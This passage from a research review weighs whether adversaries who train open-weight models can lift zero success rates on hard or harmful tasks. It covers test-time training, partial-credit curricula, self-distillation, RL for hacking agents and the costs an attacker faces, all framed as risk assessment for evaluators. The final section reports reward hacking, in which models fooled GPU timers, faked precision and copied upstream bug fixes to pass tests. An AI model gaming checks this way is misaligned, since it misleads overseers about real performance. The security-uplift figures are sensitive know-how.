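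An earlier method gives similar evidence. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combined an AlphaEvolve-style archive of up to 10,000 programs with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average of 2.35 after 200 steps with training, but only 2.10 after 600 steps without it. An 8-billion-parameter model came very close to the record with or without training, so training mattered much more for the weaker model. When every attempt had to start from the original program, the trained model did worse than the frozen model did with the archive.

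Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model was only learning to format its answers correctly. When they rewarded format alone on another problem, the model did no better than the untrained one. But a model trained on circle packing improved on other problems, so training on one problem can produce some broader skill even when that isn't the goal.

Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, worried that strong rewards for the current best solutions make a model abandon unusual ideas too early. In their version of the loop, a small extra network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change as it writes. The model earns a bonus when the prediction is poor and the model has chosen a word other than its most likely next one. The bonus shrinks as training goes on. Averaged over three runs, CURIO beat their version of TTT-Discover on five of six mathematics problems and tied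 on circle packing. The largest gain was on a problem about matrices, where a 235-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. Feng and colleagues caution that a surprising choice need not be a new idea, and they report no significance tests for their averages.

### Training compared with better search

If much of the improvement comes from reusing past attempts, a frozen model that reuses them better might not need training at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* by removing the weight updates from TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve and adding a written memory. Every few steps, the frozen model writes down which coding mistakes to avoid and which ideas raised the score. Later prompts include these notes, and the model tries to apply the ideas to other solutions.

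The frozen model with memory beat the trained one on all five mathematics problems tested. On the minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380945 with reuse alone, 0.380876 with training and 0.380862 with memory. Using memory took about 83–85% less computation than training and roughly half as long.

These results weaken the case that changing the weights is essential, but they do not settle the question. The differences are small, and Liu and colleagues took the scores for the trained models from the original papers instead of rerunning the training. They also tested only mathematical constructions, leaving out GPU programming, where the benefit of training was much clearer.

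Other comparisons are mixed. Feng and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with several frozen-model methods, including SimpleTES, which refines many separate lines of attempts. With an 8-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover won on all six mathematics problems, mostly by small margins, but lost to SimpleTES on denoising, scoring 0.647 against 0.712 on the lung-cell data. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it won narrowly on denoising and lost on one mathematics problem.

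A stronger or better-organised frozen model can also make up for the lack of training. *Evolving in Thought Space* reports that SimpleTES scored 849.3 million points on AtCoder contest 58 with the frozen gpt-oss-20b. TTT-Discover scored 848.4 million by training a model six times the size. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b scored 83.7, and a team of agents using the frozen GLM-5.2 scored 83.8.

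The best results in that paper come from combining the two approaches. A small trained model paired with the frozen GLM-5.2 scored 850.1 million in the AtCoder contest and 91.9 on the packing puzzle, where the best human score was 89.1. With gpt-oss-120b as the frozen model instead, training only the small model cost about 58% less than training gpt-oss-120b directly and scored nearly the same. *HarnessTTT* (2026) describes a similar setup, with a frozen solver and a separate trained proposer.

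A score of zero on independent attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, whether or not training is the best way to improve on those attempts. How training compares with search also matters for the decision to release weights, because search with a frozen model does not require them. Customers of a closed model can search too, unless the developer notices and stops them. An open release therefore gives an adversary whatever advantage training has over good search, which in these experiments ranges from large to none.

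### From a better score to a first success

Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that their method works only with continuous rewards, and they call extending it to sparse and pass-or-fail rewards the most important direction for future work. Like plain reinforcement learning, the method gets no signal from a group of attempts that all score zero. Feng and colleagues' version discards any group whose rewards are all equal, so even the curiosity bonus has no effect on such a group.

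TTT-Discover supports the claim that training can lift a model's success from zero, if success means beating the best human TriMul program. The frozen model failed to do this 25,600 times, and the trained model succeeded. But the frozen model could already write TriMul programs that worked, and every one of them earned some reward. The result applies to a dangerous target only if the adversary can measure progress in the same way and the model can already make some progress.

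Trainers can sometimes create such a measure. ThetaEvolve, for example, scores a failed response −0.4 if it contains no edit to the program, −0.3 if it changes nothing, −0.2 if the program crashes or produces no solution, and −0.1 if the solution breaks the rules. The model can therefore improve before it finds a valid solution. On pass-or-fail problems, researchers have also tried self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it gives when it has more information.

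Another approach is to estimate the reward from the model's own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on whole test sets without the correct answers. They estimated the reward by a majority vote over 64 answers to each question, the same kind of vote as in Wang and Heckel's second stage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. The MATH500 result was close to the same model's score after training on the correct answers.

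A model can learn from its own guesses even when most of them are wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the most common answer, even when that answer was also wrong, so they correctly received no reward.

Some voting errors remain however many attempts the model makes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by taking too few samples from those that arise because the model's most common answer is wrong. In general, the second kind can't be detected without outside information. Zuo and colleagues also found smaller gains on harder questions, which they attribute to a lack of prior knowledge. A 1.5-billion-parameter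 model improved by 45 percentage points on the easiest of MATH500's five difficulty levels and by 17 on the hardest. Voting is therefore least useful on problems that the model nearly always gets wrong, which are the ones an adversary would most want help with.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, comes closer to the pass-or-fail case. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A proof either passes or fails, so when AlphaProof cannot prove a theorem, it has no successful example to learn from. It then generates many variants of the theorem, including simpler and more general ones, and trains on them. By proving some of these variants, it learns techniques that may work on the original.

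Hubert and colleagues tested this on non-geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. With 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, AlphaProof solved 43.7%. With training on variants, it solved 53.9% using an average of 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% using an average of 500 TPU-days. With this training, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, after two to three days on each.

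Some of these problems went from unsolved to solved, which is better evidence about zeros than a faster GPU program is. But 50 TPU-days is 100 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the same problems a much longer search would have solved. AlphaProof had already spent about 80,000 TPU-days learning to prove theorems in general, and it had a perfect verifier for every variant. It still didn't solve the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 Olympiad.

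## How training can start when no attempt succeeds

When attempts are scored only as pass or fail, ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until the model succeeds once. Researchers have still trained models that never succeeded at a task to succeed reliably, by giving them partial credit, easier problems, worked examples or error messages to learn from. Their experiments bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably.

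### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a standard algorithm for training language models on pass-or-fail tasks. The model makes a group of G attempts at one problem, and the verifier gives each attempt i a reward r_i of 1 or 0. GRPO then works out an "advantage" for each attempt, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write as

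A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training favours attempts with a positive advantage, as in TTT-Discover.

If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, r̄ is 0.0625 and σ is about 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, r̄ and σ are both zero, and so is every advantage. The algorithm then treats a nearly correct attempt the same as gibberish. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this penalty keeps changing the weights when all the rewards are equal. The model may then drift without learning anything about the target.

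With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance that a group contains a success is pass@k with k = G, or

1 − (1 − p)^G

which is roughly G × p when p is small, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. With p at 1 in 1,000 and groups of 16, only 1.6% of groups contain a success, so the first useful group arrives after about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, on average. With p at 1 in 100,000, it takes about 6,250 groups, or 100,000 attempts. At the two cents an attempt that TTT-Discover cost, that would be $2,000. Larger groups don't help here, because the expected number of attempts before the first success is 1/p however the trainer groups them.

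Until that first success, the model is no better at the task than when training began. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that training on a single pass-or-fail problem in this way does no better than sampling repeatedly from the frozen model. An adversary who needs just one success would already have it by the time the training signal appeared, so the training would help only someone who needs to succeed repeatedly.

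Training on many related problems is different, because a success on one can teach the model something it needs for another.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted problems that no model could have seen before. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each one carries, and invented a small programming language for the solutions. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures mean its average success rate on the family was probably below 1 in 4,000.

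They trained the model on 742 other HAS puzzles, with 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles in every step. GRPO with a binary reward made no progress. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test. A program can pass many tests without containing the right idea. For instance, a program that rejects every robot is correct about every tape that lacks the required sequence.

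Sun and colleagues got training to work by warming up with partial credit and then switching to the binary reward. For about 450 steps, the rate of full success stayed below 1%. Then it jumped to nearly 100%, and the final model could solve the whole test set. They call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau.

During the plateau, the success rate was no longer zero. Each step contained 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success in about half the steps. Those rare successes could strengthen the right method long before the average success rate moved. An evaluator who stopped after 300 steps would have concluded that training did not work. The plateau alone took roughly 346,000 attempts, more than 13 times as many as a full TTT-Discover run.

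This is the clearest case of a model going from no successes to mastery, but the model learned a family of puzzles and never trained on the test puzzles. With only one target, the binary stage would have been pointless, because the first full success would have ended the search. An adversary using the same method would need either a supply of similar problems, each with a verifier, or partial credit that leads all the way to a first success.

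Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. When they put up to three earlier successes on a puzzle back into the group of attempts at that puzzle, the jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. The jump also came earlier when they showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue, but training became less stable.

### Easier problems

A trainer without partial credit might try to create some by estimating how promising each intermediate step is. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this idea on an artificial task. The model reads a list of the connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each, and must give the path from the centre to a named tip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, never succeeded, and four training methods, including a form of GRPO,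 all left its success rate at zero.

Two of the methods reward individual steps. VinePPO stops an attempt partway, lets the model finish it several times from that point, and uses the share of successes as the point's value. A step earns credit if it raises the value. When no continuation succeeds, every value is zero and no step earns credit. Sun and colleagues' partial credit avoids this problem because a test case can pass even if the program as a whole fails.

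The other step-level method uses a separate model to finish the attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh used models that could already solve about 65% or 85% of the hard networks, and as a result many steps now earned credit. The model in training still scored zero, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models worked too differently for the separate model's successes to guide the one in training. The fourth method encourages varied attempts in the hope that one will succeed, but its training became unstable when nearly every attempt failed. All four methods worked on networks with three branches of three points, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time.

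Adding easier problems to the training data let the model learn the hard task without any change to the algorithm. Prakash and Buvanesh trained it on an equal mixture of the hard ten-branch networks and networks with five branches of five points, and it learned both. A model trained only on the five-branch networks still reached about 65% on the ten-branch ones.

The easier problems had to require the same skills as the hard ones. When the extra networks had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then give up. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up a neighbour but not to backtrack. But mixing all the sizes worked, so a trainer does not have to know in advance which difficulty is right.

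Sun and colleagues found much the same with Manufactoria puzzles. They trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, instead of using a partial-credit warm-up. Training on the family about matching patterns in the tape led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but training on the family that treats the tape as a binary number did not. AlphaProof's practice on variants of a theorem relies on the same principle.

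The network experiment used one small model and a task for which a program can produce unlimited easier versions. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the method would also work for mathematics or programming. The method needs some problems that the model can already solve.

### Worked examples

Partial solutions can also get training started. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) raised a model's average reward on hard problems from a math benchmark from 0.091 to 0.790 by including a known solution in the prompt. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts how much of the solution the model sees, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn but not every time. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) found in a simulation that GRPO without such guidance learned the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones.

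An adversary who had the solution to the target would not need the model, so these methods matter mainly for practice problems. A few worked examples can help a lot. Cai and colleagues gave each model up to 256 attempts at a set of mathematics problems to find the limit of its ability. They then chose ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it never solved. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems before continuing with GRPO, and did all this three times. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning without the examples lowered it by 0.5 points.

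### Learning from error messages

A failed program usually produces more information than a score of zero. The computer may report a division by zero on line 73, or show an input that gave a wrong answer. Hübotter and colleagues use such messages to train a model on a single problem before the model has solved it.

Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses one model in two roles. As the student, it attempts the problem. As the teacher, it gets the problem and the error message and goes back over the student's attempt word by word, without writing a new one. For each possible next word w, the advantage is

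A(w) = log [ P(w, given the problem, the feedback and the attempt so far) / P(w, given the problem and the attempt so far) ]

The advantage is about +1.4 if the error message raises a word's probability from 10% to 40%, and about −2.3 if it lowers the probability from 50% to 5%. Training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities, so the model becomes less likely to repeat the mistake even without seeing the message. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities changed mainly at the code that set the end of the range.

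Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on single questions from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, and updating its weights after every 16 attempts. They called a question very hard if the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving it in 64 attempts. On those questions, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling. The rate was 35.6% for a frozen model that received the feedback in its prompt, possibly because the prompt filled up and earlier feedback had to be dropped. On a larger group of less difficult questions, SDPO reached 78% and repeated sampling 72.3%.

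After 321 attempts, or 20 updates, SDPO solved one question that neither of the other methods solved in 2,750 attempts. On 78% of the questions, the untrained model never succeeded even when it had feedback on an earlier attempt, so the teacher was not simply passing on answers it could already produce.

However, the experiment included only nine very hard questions, and Hübotter and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the methods had solved it. The 53.2% is therefore not a success rate for very hard questions in general. Each question counts for 11 percentage points, which is about the gap between SDPO and repeated sampling. The question that only SDPO solved is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 2,750 failures are consistent with a success rate of about 0.11%. At that rate, a frozen model would have a 30% chance of succeeding within 321 attempts.

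Even so, this experiment comes closest to an adversary's situation because the model has a single problem to solve, a pass-or-fail result and no successful example. The method depends on useful feedback and on a model that can interpret it. In ordinary training on many problems, SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its advantage over GRPO grew with model size. Error messages also add little when the reward already measures progress. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*'s experiments with GPU programs, self-distillation scored 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it.

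### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Sceptics would say that if reinforcement learning can raise a measured success rate of zero, the model could already solve the problem very occasionally, and training only made the successes more frequent. This effect is known as sharpening.

The best-known case for this is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model with 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

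Yue and colleagues checked whether some of the untrained models' late successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 questions that the untrained model had solved, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They also found that the untrained models were already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Their explanation is that training shifts probability toward approaches that often earn rewards and away from unusual ones that a few other problems need.

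*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the problems that models became able or unable to solve after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per problem on some tasks. ProRL v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 problems that its predecessor never solved, but failed on 175 that its predecessor solved. On a graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every instance given 2,048 attempts.

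These results are not very reassuring about open weights. Losing 175 problems doesn't hinder an adversary whose target is among the 48, and a rise from 12% to 96% matters a great deal to anyone who can make only a few attempts. The models also trained on broad collections of problems, so the results reveal little about training on the target itself. Wu and colleagues add that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so its success rate is exactly zero only if no correct answer exists. The practical question is whether training can raise success rates that are too low to detect by sampling.

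Sun and colleagues' puzzle results suggest that training can work even when no initial attempt succeeds, since their model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving the whole family of puzzles. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied models that use tools over several steps. They report that the trained agent's lead over the untrained one grew as both made more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. They argue that an agent can learn to combine actions in ways that repeatedly sampling the untrained model does not reproduce.

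The starting point seems to matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a partly trained model, with and without supervised fine-tuning first. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning improved results on one attempt but reduced the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. Without fine-tuning, it improved both measures. However, 32 attempts is few compared with the number Yue and colleagues used, and the model without reinforcement learning might have caught up if given more.

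Results on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, also conflict. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model adds new ways of reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested a model on Minerva with 256 attempts at each problem. It solved 63.2% of the problems before training, 66.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 55.2% after reinforcement learning. But in Zhai and Shao's experiments with agents, supervised fine-tuning reduced the range of tasks the model could solve.

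The dispute was still open in late 2026. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the versions they were trained from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often on problems the earlier version could already solve. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also re-examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved in eight attempts, and confirmed that result for only about five of them (3.5%).

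Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that exaggerating an untrained model's preferences gave no consistent gain on hard competition problems, so simple sharpening does not explain what training achieved there. They then let the untrained model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next words differed. This affected about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. The result supports both sides, because the untrained model would not have made those choices by itself but needed little other help. Making it begin every answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement.

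Some claims in the dispute rest on very little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning finds "essentially no problems" that the original model could not solve. In its 30-problem test, the share solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem.

On balance, ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics mostly sharpens abilities a model already has, at least in models that have had a lot of training. Models more clearly gained new abilities when researchers changed the procedure by adding partial credit or a teacher's examples, or when the model worked with tools. Adversaries can change the procedure too, and sharpening alone is enough to raise a score above zero if success was too rare to appear in the test.

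### When a zero is likely to give way

A score of zero is most likely to change with training when the verifier can measure progress before any attempt succeeds, as a set of test cases can. That progress must also lead towards the solution. When Sun and colleagues tried their warm-up on PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed them all.

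Without partial credit on the target task, an adversary needs practice problems that the model can sometimes solve and that require the same skills. Sun and colleagues tested how well such practice transfers to other problems by training the same 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. The model then succeeded 70–85% of the time on new problems of the same difficulty, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% at the next level and under 10% at the hardest. It could often combine two skills it had learned separately, with success rates of 60–70%. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those in which the ball's path repeats perfectly.

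Informative error messages can also help, although the evidence for a single target comes from a small experiment by Hübotter and colleagues. Since self-distillation works better in larger models, a larger open-weight model may succeed on a target where a small one fails with the same feedback.

If attempts succeed only rarely, the adversary needs no special method. Repeated sampling will eventually produce a successful attempt, and training on it could then make the model reliable.

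A success rate of zero is likely to remain zero if the only feedback from the target is whether an attempt passed, nobody has suitable practice problems or worked examples, and the failed attempts suggest that the model lacks a necessary skill. In that case, reinforcement learning on the target finds a first success no sooner than repeated sampling would. Unless the adversary can improve the model some other way, the upper bound that an evaluator calculates from the frozen model's failures still holds.

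## Which harmful tasks an adversary could train on

Almost all of the experiments described so far used tasks that a computer can check quickly and the trainer can repeat as often as they like. Many harmful tasks lack at least one of these properties. A guarded network may block an intruder after one failed attempt, and a laboratory experiment may take weeks to show whether it worked. An evaluator can't run adversarial training for every possible danger, so it helps to know first which tasks allow training on the target.

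### Four questions

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a November 2025 post (quoted in Willison, 2025) that to train a model on a task, the trainer must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and reward success. Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This rule of thumb has exceptions. The PREPEND puzzles that Sun and colleagues used were easy to verify, but training on them stalled.

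An adversary often has to practise on a copy of the target, which adds a fourth condition. An evaluator can therefore ask four questions about each task:

1. Is there a verifier, preferably one that measures progress?
2. Can the adversary reset the target or copy it? Training takes hundreds or thousands of attempts from the same starting point. A target that changes after each failure can't provide them, but a copy might.
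3. What does one attempt cost in money and time? The 25,600 attempts in a TTT-Discover run cost about two cents each. At $100 an attempt, the same run would cost $2.56 million. If each attempt took a week, the run would last almost five years even with 100 attempts going on at once.
4. Does success in the copy carry over to the real thing? Suppose a trained model succeeds in the copy 95% of the time, but there is only a 50% chance that the copy matches the target in the ways that matter. If the model fails whenever they don't match, its chance of success on the real target is about 48%.

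A clear "no" to any of the four questions rules out training on the target. If all four answers are favorable, the adversary can run the training, but whether the model ever succeeds even once still depends on partial credit, practice problems and its existing skills.

The answers differ a lot between four broad kinds of harmful task:

| Task | Verifier | Reset or copy | Cost of an attempt | Carry-over |
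|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that the adversary can run offline | Usually clear | Easy | Low | High if the version and settings match |
| Attacking a live network that notices repeated attempts | Usually clear | No reset, but a partial copy may be possible | Low in the copy, high on the real network | Depends on the copy |
| Biological or chemical work in a laboratory | A slow experiment or an unreliable predictor | A new experiment each time | Days or weeks, plus materials | Poor from software to the laboratory |
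| Persuasion | Indirect measures or a simulated listener | Impossible for one person, roughly possible for a large audience | Low with simulated people, higher with real ones | Uncertain |

### Offline software and live networks

Boyi Wei and colleagues argue that computer security is unusually well suited to this kind of improvement. Attackers normally know when an attack has worked, because they gain access or obtain hidden data, and the possible profits can justify a lot of computing.

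Targets differ in whether the attacker can start over. A program on the attacker's own computer is resettable, or "non-stateful", because a failed attempt has no lasting effect. The attacker can also run many copies of it at once. A login page that locks an account after several failures is "stateful", because each attempt changes the conditions for the next and the attacker can't reset it.

An adversary can use computing power in two ways. Adaptation-time compute improves the AI system before the attack, and deployment-time compute goes into the attack itself, for instance into more attempts. Both help against a target that can be reset. Against a live network, the adversary may have only one attempt, so the relevant measure is pass@1, the chance of succeeding the first time, and most of the work has to happen beforehand.

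What the dispute over reinforcement learning means for risk depends on whether the adversary can retry. Training that only makes rare successes more frequent adds little against a resettable target, because the adversary can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Against a live network, an adversary with a good copy of the network could use the same training to raise its chance of success from 1% to 90% before its one real attempt.

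Wei and colleagues tested five ways to improve an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools over many steps. Three use deployment-time compute: making more attempts, allowing more steps in each attempt, and having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. The other two use adaptation-time compute. In self-training, the model learns from its own successful attempts at practice tasks. In workflow refinement, the model redesigns the agent's sequence of planning and tool use. The experiments excluded help from human experts or stronger models.

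The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model. It worked on "capture the flag" exercises, security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers used three sets of them:

- InterCode CTF has 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Ten were unsolvable, so the researchers removed them and split the rest into 54 for development and 36 for testing.
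- NYU CTF has 200 puzzles from a competition run by New York University.
- Cybench has 40 puzzles from four other competitions.

More attempts and more steps raised the scores on all three sets, with diminishing returns. Extra steps sometimes didn't help because the agent got stuck repeating the same command. The researchers tried the other three methods only on InterCode.

They then compared the methods on the 36 InterCode test puzzles, with a budget of eight hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Those eight hours cost less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of the puzzles with one attempt each. The best method raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, or about 29 puzzles instead of 21. A small amount of money can therefore greatly change the score an evaluator would report.

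The best method was rewriting the instructions, which doesn't change the weights. The eight-hour budget allowed up to 15 rewrites, each followed by a new attempt, or 33 plain attempts. Self-training used 7.1 of those hours and left time for at most three attempts. The headline figure also compares a single attempt by the original agent with several attempts by the improved one, so some of the gain comes from making more attempts.

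Self-training worked on a small scale. The model solved 33 of the development puzzles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those solutions. After five passes through them, it did better on the test puzzles for every number of attempts they measured. After ten passes, its answers had become less varied, which lowered its score when it could make many attempts.

The self-training did not use the test puzzles, so the result shows that practice can transfer to new puzzles from the same competition. This kind of transfer is closer to what an adversary would need against a live network than training on the target itself. Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gather information about a network, build a copy and practise on it. They did not build one, and they left reinforcement learning to future work.

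Their model is also old now. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes an early test in which GPT-4 exploited most of a set of real, publicly known software flaws, while eight open models exploited none. It also reports that newer open-weight models have narrowed the gap.

### Reinforcement learning on security tasks in 2026

More recently, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to gain full control of a Linux computer, starting from an ordinary user's account. They wanted a small model that security teams could run on their own computers, without sending sensitive data to an AI company. They trained the model on automatically generated practice machines and tested it ten times on each of 12 separate scenarios.

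The original model succeeded in 40.8% of the runs. It succeeded in 79.2% after learning to imitate a stronger open-weight model, and in 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Normann and colleagues estimate that the training cost $121. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger closed model, succeeded every time.

All eight of the trained model's failures came from one scenario, which involved a kind of weakness the researchers had deliberately left out of the practice machines. The model succeeded in only two of ten runs of that scenario, whereas Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model with no special training, succeeded in all ten. Practice carried over well to unfamiliar machines with familiar weaknesses but badly to a new kind of weakness, so an adversary who doesn't know a network's weaknesses can't be sure of practising on the right ones.

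Training for too long also made the model less successful on unfamiliar machines. The researchers tried four versions of the reward and regularly tested the model on machines it had not trained on. Success on these machines peaked at 87–90%, then fell to 75–87% by the end, while success on the training machines stayed high. An adversary who looked only at the training results would have missed the decline.

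*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a similar experiment in training a model to reproduce known software bugs. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, scored 5.7 on the company's test before further training. Training it to imitate a larger Xiaomi model raised the score to 31.3, and reinforcement learning on about 1,000 tasks raised it to 47.0. The test tasks were new but of the same kind as the training tasks.

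The report also lists a score of 80.2 for the company's largest new model on a security test where the previous generation scored 0.0. This comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning, or any other single stage of training, contributed to the difference, because the two are different models and the new one also had other training before the reinforcement learning began.

The larger model also scored 94.0 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known bugs, but 17.8 on ExploitGym, which requires it to develop a bug into a working attack. An evaluator who found that training had greatly improved the first skill would still have to test the second, even though the two are related.

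*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) compares reinforcement learning rewards for the defensive task of finding flaws in source code. Rewarding only the model's final verdict produced an accuracy of 0.567. Also rewarding the model for identifying the type of flaw and pointing to the right evidence produced 0.633. Reinforcement learning brought almost no improvement without supervised fine-tuning first.

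These results give good answers to the first three questions for many security tasks, and to the fourth when the practice tasks closely resemble the target. None of the experiments trained a model on one real target that it had never managed to attack, so they don't show how often such training would succeed.

### When the verifier is wrong

An adversary can check attempts at a capture-the-flag puzzle against an exact answer, but for many harmful tasks would need a simulator or a predictor (a program that estimates whether something would work) to score them. Simulators and predictors make mistakes, and training reinforces any attempt that earns a reward, including one that only exploits a mistake, which researchers call reward hacking.

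A small calculation shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose an attempt really succeeds with probability p. The verifier accepts every real success, but it also accepts a fraction f of the failures. The share of accepted attempts that are real successes is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 10% of attempts succeed and the verifier wrongly rewards 1% of failures, about 92% of the rewards go to real successes. If only 0.1% of attempts succeed and the verifier's error rate is the same, about 9% do. The other 91% go to failures, and training makes similar failures more common. The model may also learn to exploit the verifier's errors more easily than it learns the task, in which case the error rate rises during training. The average reward can then climb towards its maximum while the rate of real success does not change. An imperfect verifier therefore does the most damage when real success is rare, which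 is when an adversary would most want training to help.

GPU programming provides a well-documented harmless case. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to make GPU programs faster. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions at once, but the test timed only the main one. The model learned to put work in other queues, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. Of 250 programs, 82 used this trick, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. The test was fixed by making the timer wait for every queue.

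Later checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) found more tricks and rejected 589 GPU programs written by AI agents, or 14.5% of all submissions. The most common trick was to do the arithmetic less precisely than the task required and then convert the answer back to the required format. Some programs replaced the timing function with one that reported shorter times. Others saved the right answer during the correctness check and reused it during the speed test.

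Even a score earned without gaming the test may not fully reflect performance in practice. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) notes that scores for isolated GPU programs often correlate strongly with performance inside a complete AI system but are not equivalent to it. Its own test runs each program in a setting close to real use.

Xiaomi had a similar problem when training models to repair bugs in well-known open-source software. The models sometimes downloaded a newer version of the software and copied the fix instead of working out a repair. For example, a model asked to repair an error in the plotting library Matplotlib fetched the latest version to read the answer. The repaired code passed the tests, so the model earned the reward.

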